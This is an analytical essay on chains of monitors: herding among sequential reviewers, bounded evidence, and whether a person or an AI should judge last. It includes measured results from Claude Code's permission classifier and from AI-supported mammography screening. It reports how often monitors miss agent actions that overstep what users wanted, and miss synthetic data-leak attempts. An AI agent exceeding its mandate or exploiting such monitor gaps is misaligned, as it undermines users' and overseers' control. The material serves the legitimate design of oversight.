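We again use the gated chain with 1% harm and σ = 0.5, and assume a miss is between 6.3 and 63 times as bad as a false alarm. The table compares settings tuned for ratios of 6.3, 20 and 63. The last three columns give the loss per case, measured in false alarms.

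| Tuned for a miss cost of | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Loss if a miss costs 6.3 | Loss if it costs 20 | Loss if it costs 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 0.8% | 43.9% | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.285 |
| 20 | 2.7% | 28.4% | 0.044 | 0.083 | 0.205 |
| 63 | 7.3% | 15.9% | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.172 |

The middle setting is the best of the three when a miss is as bad as about 12 to 36 false alarms. It is also a safe choice outside that range, since its loss is never more than about 23% above the best setting's. Choosing the wrong extreme setting is much worse. If a miss is really as bad as 6.3 false alarms, the setting tuned for 63 more than doubles the loss.

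If the team can assign probabilities to the possible costs of a miss, it should tune the chain for the average cost, because the loss from any fixed setting rises linearly with the cost of a miss. If every value between 6.3 and 63 is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 25, somewhat above that scale's midpoint of 20.

Sometimes a more precise estimate of costs would not change the decision. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether a robot should stop and start again when a monitor predicts failure. They varied the assumed cost of the robot's time, relative to a reset, over a tenfold range. One monitor raised an alarm when the robot stopped making progress, and acting on its alarms cost more than ignoring them throughout that range. It interrupted 7.25% of attempts that would have succeeded. Fewer false alarms could have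 made the monitor worth acting on, but under the main cost assumption that rate would have had to fall to about 1%.

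## Monitors with limited evidence: when later verdicts stop adding information

In the Gaussian example, a monitor with an extreme enough score can overrule any series of earlier verdicts. Many real monitors never have evidence that strong. A monitor has a bounded signal if its likelihood ratio always stays between two fixed limits, Lmin and Lmax. If the range between them is narrow, a later monitor that weighs everything correctly may have to repeat the earlier verdict every time.

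The simplest example is a monitor whose own evidence is a yes or a no, such as a pattern matcher. If its false-positive rate is F and its detection rate is D, its likelihood ratio can only be D/F for a yes or (1 − D)/(1 − F) for a no. A rating from 1 to 5 allows five likelihood ratios. A classifier that reports every probability above 0.99 as 0.99 gives all those cases the same likelihood ratio, so its clearest cases count only as much as the average capped case.

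Whether evidence is limited depends on the range of the likelihood ratio, not the range of the score. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* compares two scores s that both run from 0 to 1. If the density is 1/2 + s in one kind of case and 3/2 − s in the other, the likelihood ratio stays between 1/3 and 3. If the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, it can take any positive value. Evidence can also be limited in only one direction. For example, a scanner that recognises known malware with near certainty may have only weak evidence that a file is harmless.

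No test can show that a monitor's evidence is unbounded, because very rare strong evidence looks the same in the data as no strong evidence. Suppose 60% of harmful test cases get the top rating and none of 300 harmless ones do. The true rate among harmless cases could still be about 1%, so the designer can rely on a likelihood ratio of 60 but not 600.

### Can the second monitor change the outcome?

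The second monitor flags when its likelihood ratio is above a threshold that depends on the first verdict. As before, let T = c10 · p0 / (c01 · (1 − p0)), and let F1, D1 and M1 be the first monitor's false-positive, detection and miss rates. The second monitor can overturn a flag only if

Lmin < T · F1 / D1

and can overturn a pass only if

Lmax > T · (1 − F1) / M1

In a gated chain, only the condition for flags matters, because passes are final. If neither condition holds in an open chain, the second monitor can never change the outcome.

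Suppose 1% of cases are harmful and a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, so T = 1. The first monitor flags 5% of harmless cases and 90% of harmful ones. The second monitor's own evidence is either a yes or a no, and it is a yes in 15% of harmless cases and 80% of harmful ones.

- After a flag, the second monitor's threshold is 0.05/0.90, or 0.056. Its most reassuring evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.85, or 0.24, which is too high to overturn the flag.
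- After a pass, its threshold is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Its most incriminating evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.15, or 5.3, which is too low to overturn the pass.

The second monitor performs well above chance, but it has no effect here or in any other case where a miss is between about 23 and 176 times as bad as a false alarm. Its evidence matters only outside that range.

A second monitor can change outcomes without improving them. Suppose a team puts these two monitors in a gated chain and lets the second one's yes or no decide every flagged case. In 100,000 cases, false alarms fall from 4,950 to about 740, but misses rise from 100 to 280. The total loss nearly doubles, from the equivalent of 14,850 false alarms to about 28,500.

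The second monitor might become useful if it gave a confidence level with each verdict. Suppose it gives a confident yes in 40% of harmful cases, which is half of its yeses there, and in only 2% of harmless cases. A confident yes then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.02, or 20, which is enough to overturn a pass. Overturning passes on this basis cuts misses from 100 to 60, adds about 1,900 false alarms, and lowers the total loss by 14%.

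### How a herd starts

In a longer chain, even monitors that all start out useful can stop adding information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this happens when people decide in turn and see all the earlier decisions. Banerjee (1992) reached a similar conclusion with a model in which people choose from a continuous range of options and only the exact right one pays.

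Suppose harmful and harmless cases are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad. Each monitor has one piece of yes-or-no evidence, which is right with probability a and independent of the other monitors' evidence given whether the case is harmful. If a monitor's information is evenly balanced, it follows its own evidence.

1. The first monitor has only its own evidence, so its verdict reveals that evidence.
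2. If the second monitor's evidence agrees with the first verdict, it repeats the verdict. If not, the two cancel and it follows its own evidence. Either way, its verdict reveals its evidence too.
3. If the first two monitors both flag, the third has two pieces of evidence of harm and at most one against. It flags whatever its own evidence is.
4. The fourth monitor learns nothing from the third one's flag, so it is in the same position and also flags. So does every monitor after it.

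If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel and the third monitor starts afresh. A herd therefore starts as soon as one verdict leads by two. Each pair of monitors agrees on the right verdict with probability a² and on the wrong one with probability (1 − a)², so the herd is wrong with probability

(1 − a)² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

For a = 0.7 this is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%. The next table compares the last verdict in such a chain with a majority vote of monitors that do not see one another's verdicts.

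| Number of monitors | Error rate, each sees all earlier verdicts | Error rate, majority of blind verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 15.5% | 2.6% |

Going from 5 monitors to 21 removes most of the blind panel's errors but lowers the chain's error rate by less than three percentage points. On average, a herd starts after three or four verdicts.

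Unanimous verdicts in such a chain are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent verdicts. If all ten monitors flag a case, the odds of harm are (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, because only the first two flags carry information. Treating all ten as independent evidence would give odds of about 4,800 to 1. The verdicts also depend on the order of the evidence. If two monitors with evidence of harm come before two with evidence of harmlessness, all four flag the case, but in the reverse order all four pass it.

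The way monitors break ties has a large effect on the chance of a wrong herd. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that a monitor with balanced information tosses a coin. At a = 0.7, this raises the chance of a wrong herd to 24.7%, from 15.5% when tied monitors follow their own evidence. With a coin toss, the second monitor may repeat the first verdict against its own evidence, and the third can't detect whether it did. A monitor that slightly overrates its own evidence would follow that evidence in a tie, which helps the monitors after it.

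Where harm is rare, the base rate and costs seldom balance exactly, and a herd can start even sooner. With 1% harm and a miss as bad as about 50 false alarms, T is 2. A single pass by the first monitor then makes all the others pass, while a herd of flags still needs flags to lead passes by two. A long chain misses 38% of harmful cases, compared with 30% for one monitor alone, but its total loss is still lower because its false-positive rate falls from 30% to 11%. If a miss is less than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm, every monitor, including the first, ignores its own evidence and passes everything.

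### Bounded and unbounded evidence

Evidence richer than a yes or no can still lead to wrong herds if its strength is limited. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed this in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* for an endless chain in which every monitor sees all earlier verdicts, knows the rules behind them and shares the same goal. Eventually all the monitors give the same verdict. If their evidence is unbounded, meaning it can be arbitrarily strong in either direction, that verdict is certain to be right. If their evidence is bounded, the verdict can be wrong, unless the starting odds already make every monitor choose the right one.

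With unbounded evidence, some monitors always have a score strong enough to make them dissent. If the odds of harm settled at some finite level, monitors would keep dissenting at a steady rate that differed between harmful and harmless cases. Anyone watching the verdicts could then use that rate to learn whether the case was harmful, so the odds could not have settled.

Bounded evidence sets a limit on accuracy that a designer can calculate. Suppose harm and harmlessness are equally likely at the start, errors cost the same, and a monitor's evidence can multiply or divide the odds by at most B. Its evidence matters only while the odds from earlier verdicts are between 1/B and B. Its verdict can then move them by at most another factor of B, so they never go beyond B² in either direction. The error rate therefore can't fall below

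1 / (1 + B²)

however many monitors judge the case. When a = 0.7, B is 7/3 and this limit is the 15.5% calculated above. To have any chance of an error rate of 1%, a long chain needs monitors whose evidence can shift the odds about tenfold. A blind panel has no such limit, because enough weak independent votes can outweigh any doubt.

Monitors with bounded evidence don't always end up ignoring it completely. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* include an example of a graded score that can at most double the odds of harm or reduce them by a third. With even starting odds and both kinds of error counting equally, each agreeing verdict moves the odds by less than the one before, and they approach either 3 to 2 in favour of harm or 2 to 1 against it. At those limits, the strongest opposing evidence would only bring the odds back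 to even. The chain ends up flagging 75% of harmful cases, but also half of the harmless ones. Its average error rate is 37.5%, compared with about 44% for a single monitor.

### Why unbounded evidence may correct an error slowly

Smith and Sørensen's result doesn't cover how long a chain takes to reach the right verdict. In the running Gaussian example, where 70% of cases are harmful, four passes in a row lower the probability of harm to 18%, and six more lower it only to 11%. The eleventh monitor then needs a score above 2.58 to flag, and only 5.7% of harmful cases produce one. If the ten passes were wrong, the chain would probably keep passing the case for some time.

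Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, calculated how slow this is. The logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the number of monitors, n, when monitors share their scores, but in proportion to √(ln n) when they share only verdicts and the noise is Gaussian. Doubling the log odds therefore requires twice as many monitors if they share scores, but about n⁴ monitors if they share only verdicts, so a chain of 100 would have to grow to about 100 million.

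In the Gaussian case, very long runs of wrong verdicts are common enough that the expected number of verdicts before the chain stops making mistakes is infinite, though most chains settle much sooner. The expected number can be finite if strong evidence is more common than under Gaussian noise, but the error rate still falls more slowly than it would with shared scores. For a chain of three or ten monitors, it therefore makes little difference whether the evidence is bounded or just very rarely strong.

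### When each monitor sees only the previous verdict

Some chains pass on only the latest verdict. With the same yes-or-no evidence and a = 0.7, the second monitor has one verdict and one piece of evidence, each right 70% of the time. It follows its own evidence if they conflict, so its error rate is 30%. Every later monitor is in the same position, so if each one minimizes its own error rate, the chain never improves on its first monitor.

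Setting the rules for the chain as a whole lowers the final error rate. Suppose the second monitor flags only if both its own evidence and the first verdict point to harm, and the third flags if either its own evidence or the second verdict does. The second monitor is still wrong 30% of the time, but most of its errors are now misses, so its flags are stronger evidence of harm. The third monitor's error rate then falls from 30% to 25.8%, compared with 21.6% in a chain of three where the last monitor sees both earlier verdicts.

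Even with good rules, error falls more slowly in a long chain than in a star network, where all monitors report to one judge. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win proved that when each stage sends a message only to the next, the error probability falls more slowly than exponentially with the number of stages. *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions* contrasts this with the exponential fall in a star network. In the star network with Gaussian noise, each further adviser eventually cuts the risk by about 7.6%, whereas the percentage cut from each further stage in a chain shrinks towards zero.

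Relaying a verdict without adding evidence is worse still, because each step can only lose information. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, model messages that may flip at every step. If the chance of a flip is 5% in either direction, the message is right with probability (1 + 0.9^t)/2 after t steps, or 67% after ten steps and 56% after twenty. Many independent relay chains can make up for this if the receiver knows the flip rates exactly. If the receiver is even slightly unsure whether flags or passes flip more often, what it can learn shrinks towards nothing as the chains get longer, however many there are. An AI system that passes findings from one agent's summary to the next could have this problem, so the final monitor should see the original verdicts.

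Before adding a monitor to a chain, a designer can run it on labelled cases and count how often its evidence would be strong enough to overturn the verdict it receives, and how often overturning that verdict would be correct. A monitor that would almost never overturn a verdict will add little as another stage, but it may still be useful as an adviser that doesn't see earlier verdicts.

### Ways to keep later verdicts informative

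The most direct remedy is to let the early monitors judge without seeing any verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that hiding the first n decisions until all n people have decided may improve on a chain in which everyone sees everything. With eleven monitors and a = 0.7, the effect is large:

| Arrangement | Error rate of the eleventh verdict |
|---|---|
| Every monitor sees all earlier verdicts | 15.7% |
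| The first five judge blind, the rest see all earlier verdicts | 10.4% |
| The first ten judge blind, the eleventh sees all their verdicts | 7.8% |

However, the designer has to pay for all the blind monitors on every case, whereas a gated chain can stop early.

If the monitors have to see earlier verdicts, each can report its verdict and, separately, what its own evidence indicates. In this model, that also lowers the eleventh monitor's error rate to 7.8%, because a monitor's evidence isn't lost when its verdict follows the earlier ones. This works only if a monitor can judge its evidence as if it hadn't seen the verdicts, which is doubtful for language models that tend to conform.

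Finer grades usually help too. *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks* describes a scheme by Cover in which each stage passes on one of four messages instead of two. As the chain grows, its error probability approaches zero even with bounded evidence. But an extra grade can make results worse if monitors use it to avoid risk. In an example from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, people have evidence that is right 70% of the time, and their penalty is the square of their error. If they can choose only 0 or 1, the first person follows the evidence, at an expected penalty of 0.30. Adding a middle option of 1/2 lowers the penalty to 0.25, so the first person chooses it whatever the evidence, and so does everyone after. With five options, the typical error of the eventual choice falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. A designer who offers an "unsure" grade should therefore check that monitors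 don't give it to nearly every case.

Giving the first monitor slightly better evidence can make the whole chain less accurate. If the first monitor is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the second monitor defers to the first, and so do all the rest. The chain's error rate is then 29%, nearly twice the 15.5% it would have if the first monitor were also right 70% of the time. A shared hint, such as a risk label attached to the case, has the same effect if every monitor sees it from the start. A hint that arrives after a herd has started can help but can't hurt, because the verdicts have already stopped adding information that it could displace.

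Fresh evidence during the chain, such as the result of running suspicious code in a sandbox, can therefore be very effective. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often people whose own evidence is right 75% of the time would be in the correct herd by the thousandth decision. They would be in it 81% of the time without public evidence, 86% with an average of one public signal in the whole series, and 98% with an average of ten. Each public signal was only as accurate as one person's own evidence.

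A designer can also spend money on improving every monitor. In *Observational Learning with a Budget*, Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025) studied how to divide a limited budget between accuracy in the two kinds of case. Here, that means dividing it between raising the detection rate and lowering the false-positive rate of all the monitors. If the budget is too small to make either accuracy perfect, the best plan is always either to spend everything on whichever accuracy is already higher or to make the two equal.

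A small improvement in only one of the monitors' two error rates can make the chain less accurate. Suppose every monitor detects 70% of harmful cases, and the designer lowers their false-positive rates from 30% to 29%. A flag now slightly outweighs a pass, so a single flag by the first monitor starts a herd, and the chain's error rate jumps from 15.5% to about 24%. The jump is so sharp because all the monitors have identical yes-or-no evidence, and a flag and a pass used to cancel exactly. The error rate would change less abruptly if the monitors had varied scores, but the example is a good reason to test an improved monitor inside the chain before adopting it.

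A monitor that reads earlier verdicts correctly can also end a wrong herd if its own evidence is strong enough. In the chain with ten flags, a monitor that is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 when its evidence points to harmlessness. That outweighs the true odds of 5.4 to 1, so it passes the case. If it mistook the flags for independent evidence, it would calculate odds of 4,800 to 1 and flag the case. Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn*, prove that a wrong herd among people who make this mistake eventually breaks if there is always at least some fixed positive chance that the next person will learn to read the history correctly and then reverse the verdict.

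Finally, monitors should discount verdicts that may not reflect any evidence. For example, a filter might flag automatically whenever it times out. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, studied chains in which a known share of participants always give the same verdict. If 20% of verdicts are automatic flags and a = 0.7, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.44, or 1.7, instead of 2.3. A pass is as informative as before, because it can't be automatic. Once more than about 31% of verdicts are automatic flags, starting a herd of flags takes three flags in a row instead of two, and the chance that a harmless case ends in a herd of flags drops from about 37% to 21%.

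But discounting can't recover the lost information. With 20% automatic flags, the chain's average error rate is still about 23% when every other monitor applies the correct discount. If the filter labels its timeouts so that later monitors can ignore them, the error rate returns to 15.5%.

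## Choosing which monitor, or person, judges last

Monitors in a real chain usually differ in quality, so the designer has to decide which one judges last. Often the choice is between a person and an AI system. If the monitors know each other's error rates, the more accurate one should usually judge last. If they don't, the choice also depends on how the last monitor misjudges the first one's error rates, and a person may misjudge them differently from an AI system.

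### The better monitor usually belongs last

Suppose one monitor has a noise variance of 1 and the other 0.25, with p0 = 0.3 and equal costs. The better monitor alone has a Bayes risk of 0.139. The table gives the risk for both orders. In the middle column, the designer has tuned both stages and the last monitor knows the first one's error rates. In the right-hand column, both monitors use the true prior and the last one assumes the first is as accurate as itself.

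| Order | Error rates known | Last monitor assumes equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker monitor first, better one last | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Better monitor first, weaker one last | 0.133 | 0.152 |

The last monitor uses its own full score but receives only a yes or no from the first. Putting the better monitor last therefore loses detail only from the weaker monitor's score. Pooling both full scores would lower the risk to 0.116.

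The right-hand column shows how much the results depend on estimating the first monitor's quality correctly. A sharp monitor gains nothing from a weak filter if it treats the filter as its equal. When a weak monitor judges last and underrates the sharp one before it, it overrules that monitor too often, and the chain does worse than the sharp monitor alone.

For some kinds of evidence, the better monitor should judge first. In *On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment*, Papastavrou and Athans constructed two monitors whose best order depends on the base rate and costs. When these balance, so that T = 1, the error probability is 0.200 with the better monitor first and 0.2125 with it last. When T = 0.4, the better monitor should be last. It should also be last at T = 1 if the first monitor can send three grades instead of two, because the weaker monitor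 has only three possible observations and can then report which one it made.

Papastavrou and Athans proved that the better monitor should always judge last when scores are exponentially distributed, and their calculations suggested the same for Gaussian scores. Dang (2017), in *Optimal Role Assignment in Heterogeneous Juror Panels*, reached the same conclusion for an adviser and a decider with Gaussian scores and with two other types of score. But when two people vote without seeing each other's votes and a third only breaks ties, Dang found that the person of middling ability should be the tie-breaker.

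### Best priors for unequal monitors

When two equally good monitors don't know each other's error rates, the first should lean towards the less likely hypothesis and the last towards the more likely one. Seo and colleagues tested whether this holds when the monitors are not equally good.

The pattern stays the same when the first monitor is slightly better, with a noise variance of 0.8 against the last monitor's 1. At p0 = 0.3 the best priors are about 0.38 and 0.21, compared with 0.38 and 0.23 for equal monitors. The last monitor doesn't take its predecessor's improvement into account, so its thresholds depend only on its own noise and prior. For any given last-stage prior, the formula for the first monitor's best prior therefore gives the same answer as before.

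With variances of 1 and then 0.25, the last monitor is much better and the pattern changes:

| True prior p0 | Best prior for stage 1 | Best prior for stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The last monitor's prior should now lean towards the unlikely hypothesis, because the monitor gives the first verdict too much weight. At p0 = 0.3, it treats a flag as multiplying the odds of harm by 3.3, when the real factor is 1.4. Harm is common at this p0, so most first verdicts are flags, and the last monitor flags too readily after them. Raising its prior for "harmless" from 0.30 to 0.75 moves its threshold after a flag from −0.01 to 0.17, close to the correct value of 0.23.

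This correction also raises the threshold after a pass to 1.04, when it should be about 0.71. The first monitor can limit the damage by passing fewer cases. With a prior of 0.24, it flags 89% of cases instead of 83%. It therefore leans towards the more likely hypothesis, whereas in a chain of equals it should lean away from it.

When the base rate is more extreme, the first monitor's bias should reverse again. At p0 = 0.10, the last monitor's best prior is still below one half, so both of its thresholds are fairly low. The first verdict then decides mostly cases that look harmless, and the first monitor should act as if harm were rarer than it is. The first monitor's best prior therefore crosses the true prior three times, at p0 of about 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. At the two outer crossings, the last monitor's best prior is exactly one half.

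Seo and colleagues derived a condition on the two noise levels that guarantees at least three crossings. If the first monitor's variance is 1, the condition holds when the last monitor's is below about 0.42. A designer who knows only that the last monitor is much better therefore can't tell which way to adjust the first one.

As with equal monitors, supplying the error rates works better than distorting the priors. In the example with p0 = 0.3, the best wrong priors lower the risk from 0.139 to 0.134, while supplying the error rates lowers it to 0.123.

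### Choosing between two first monitors

Suppose two candidates for the first stage have equally good evidence but different working priors, and so different thresholds. They disagree only when the first score falls between those thresholds, in which case the candidate with the lower threshold flags and the other passes. The disagreement changes the outcome only if the second monitor's score also falls between the threshold it uses after a flag and the one it uses after a pass.

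Call a case decisive if both scores fall in these ranges. Seo and colleagues showed that the candidate with the lower threshold is the better choice if and only if

P(decisive | harmful) / P(decisive | harmless) ≥ c10 · p0 / (c01 · (1 − p0))

In the running example of two equal monitors, the candidates have priors of 0.30 and 0.38, and the last monitor has a prior of 0.23. The left-hand side is 0.365 and the right-hand side is 0.3/0.7, or 0.429, so the candidate with 0.38 is better. But if the last monitor makes the choice, it uses its own prior. The right-hand side becomes 0.23/0.77, or 0.299, so it chooses the candidate with 0.30.

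With equal noise, the last monitor chooses the right first monitor only if its own prior is in a small range, which never includes its best prior. Seo and colleagues report that this problem disappears when the last monitor is much better than the first. By their criterion, however, it can remain when the noise variance is 1 for the first monitor and 0.25 for the last. The last monitor chooses correctly at p0 = 0.10, but at p0 = 0.30, where its own prior is 0.75, it chooses a first monitor with a prior of 0.30 over the better one with 0.24.

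A monitor whose prior compensates for someone else's errors is therefore bad at judging the others in the chain, so someone who knows the base rate has to assemble it. The same applies when a company asks a reviewer to pick their own AI adviser.

### People as stages

A designer can retrain an AI monitor but can't set a person's prior. To model people, Seo and colleagues used the Prelec weighting function, which comes from research on how people make risky choices. It replaces a true probability p with

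w(p) = exp(−β · (−ln p)^α)

When α is below 1, the person overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, as people typically do. The distortion reverses when α is above 1. The parameter β determines where the curve crosses the true probability. For example, if that point is one half and α is 0.65, the person treats a probability of 1% as about 9% and one of 30% as about 37%.

Seo and colleagues chose the values of α and β that brought the function closest to the best priors at each stage. They then calculated the largest increase in risk, across all base rates, from using this function instead of the best priors.

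| Noise variances | Extra risk with fitted Prelec priors | Extra risk with correct priors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0039 |
| 1, then 0.25 | 0.0187 | 0.0060 |

Prelec priors do better than correct priors when the first monitor is the better observer. They do worse when the last monitor is much better, because a Prelec curve always rises and crosses the true probability only once, while the best priors rise and fall.

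Seo and colleagues concluded from this that an AI with less noise than the person making the decision can advise that person well. If the AI has more noise, they suggested that perhaps the person should advise and the AI should decide. Both recommendations put the better observer first, contrary to the usual answer when error rates are known.

The calculation doesn't show that this order is better, because it compares each order with its own best version, not with the other order. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 0.25, the risk is 0.139 when the better monitor goes last and both monitors use the true prior. The risk is about 0.144 when the better monitor goes first, even with the best wrong priors.

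The fitted curves also don't describe typical people. For the last of two equal monitors at p0 = 0.3, the best prior is 0.23, which requires an α of about 1.36. A person with an α of 0.65 would have a prior of 0.37. If the first monitor uses the true prior, this person's verdicts have a risk of 0.222, slightly worse than the 0.221 for a correct prior. The same distortion helps slightly when the person is a much better observer than the first monitor, lowering the risk from 0.139 to 0.137. Overweighting small probabilities therefore suits a reviewer who follows a weak filter better than one who follows a strong filter.

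Experiments with people also give little support to putting the better observer first. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated analysis of 420 papers, puts this average loss at 0.35 standard deviations, although the combinations did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone.

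If the person makes the final decision, these results match what the model predicts for a weak last monitor that underrates a strong first one. But the studies cover many tasks and ways of working, so they don't isolate the effect of the order of judging.

### Human approval of an agent's actions

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared the automated check with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The dangerous command did not run even if they approved it.

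The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier alone caught 800 of them and the testers alone caught 6. It follows that both caught 137 and neither caught 110, which is enough to estimate how the two would perform together:

| Who can stop the command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 (13.6%) |
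| Classifier alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either one | 943 (89.6%) |
| Only both together | 137 (13.0%) |

Having a person review everything the classifier passed would have added 6 catches. Requiring a person to confirm each block would have removed 800 catches, if the person had paid no more attention to blocked commands than to ordinary prompts. A warning from the classifier would probably make people more careful, but the study did not test this because it measured the two monitors separately, not in a chain.

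Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. A long run of harmless prompts could have raised the testers' estimate of how often commands are harmless, and so raised their threshold for refusing, or they could have stopped reading. Only the first explanation necessarily implies fewer false alarms late in a session. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The decline does support the assumption behind Turan's simulated reviewer that each extra review can make later ones worse.

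The size of the gap may not carry over to other reviewers, because the testers were not protecting their own code and each saw only one planted command. Outside the study, users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. People can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, but the difference suggests they look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones.

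Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences between users or tasks could explain part of the gap.

Claude Code still gives people the final decision in some cases. It returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study gives little reason to put a person after the classifier on every action, but it provides less evidence about having a person review only a few difficult cases.

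### Mammography as a chain

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested a chain in which people always decided last. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women, who were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists.

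Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The second reader could see the first one's assessment.
3. All readers saw the risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unaided and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas.
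4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and could refer difficult cases to a joint meeting.

This is an open chain that passes on a score, because the AI could neither clear a woman nor recall one. The score affected both how many radiologists read an examination and what they knew about it. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in 7.2% of those with a score of 10 and about 0.1% of those with lower scores. Lång and colleagues expected readers who knew how common cancer was at each score to raise their threshold for low-risk examinations and lower it for high-risk ones, as they should under Bayes' theorem.

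In the full trial, Gommers and colleagues found that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI support, but chance could explain that difference. In the earlier analysis, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

The radiologists often overruled the AI. In the earlier analysis, it marked 490 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled 189, of whom 136 (72%) had cancer. If they had recalled all 490, only about 28% of recalls would have found a known cancer. Only later follow-up could show whether they had wrongly dismissed any of the others.

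The trial supports the whole arrangement, but it can't show which part produced the gain, because the risk scores, the marks and the number of readers all changed together. It also can't show that people should decide last, because it didn't test letting the AI decide last or hiding its score from the readers. All readings took place at one Swedish centre with one AI system and one type of machine, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced.

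In a smaller experiment, reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the AI's calibration didn't fit the cases. Radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them with cancer. In ordinary screening, readers had detected 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, without AI, they detected 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women, as one would expect from readers who think cancer is common. When the researchers then added advice from an AI calibrated for ordinary screening, detection fell to 75% and correct clearances rose to 86%.

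The AI's advice moved the readers part of the way back towards the thresholds of ordinary screening. Human reviewers' error rates on a test set full of harmful cases may therefore not hold in use, whether or not an AI stage comes before the reviewers.

The designer can also change when the person sees the AI's verdict. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared participants in a clinical imaging study who saw the AI's inference from the start with others who saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. The risk of anchoring on the AI was higher in the first group, although its members felt that the AI made them faster and more confident. Recording a provisional verdict first takes more of the reviewer's time, but it lets the designer measure the reviewer's own error rates and how often the AI changes their mind.

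## What measured two-stage systems show

Developers have published error rates for several working chains of AI monitors, and these can be compared with the theory of gated chains. Where a pass by the first monitor is final, that monitor is usually set to flag too much rather than too little, as it should be in theory. But the developers chose these settings by trial and measurement, and none compared the results with the thresholds or priors that the formulas would give.

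### Claude Code's permission classifier

Anthropic tested auto mode's fast filter (stage 1) and the full two-stage chain on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
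| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 can only remove flags, so the size of the drop in each rate matters, not the direction. Stage 2 upheld about 4.7% of stage 1's false flags (0.4/8.5) and 89% of its correct flags on overstepping actions (83/93.4).

The two stages' prompts differ only in the final instruction, so the only sign of stage 1's flag is that stage 2 runs at all. If stage 2 treats flagged actions as ordinary traffic, the designer can correct for this by tuning stage 2's final instruction on actions that stage 1 has flagged.

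How much the second stage helps depends on how common harm is, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose one in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier is harmful, and that the miss rates for overstepping actions apply to all of them. A million actions then divide as follows:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by stage 1 | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
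| Blocked after both stages | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |

Even after both stages, about five blocks in six are false.

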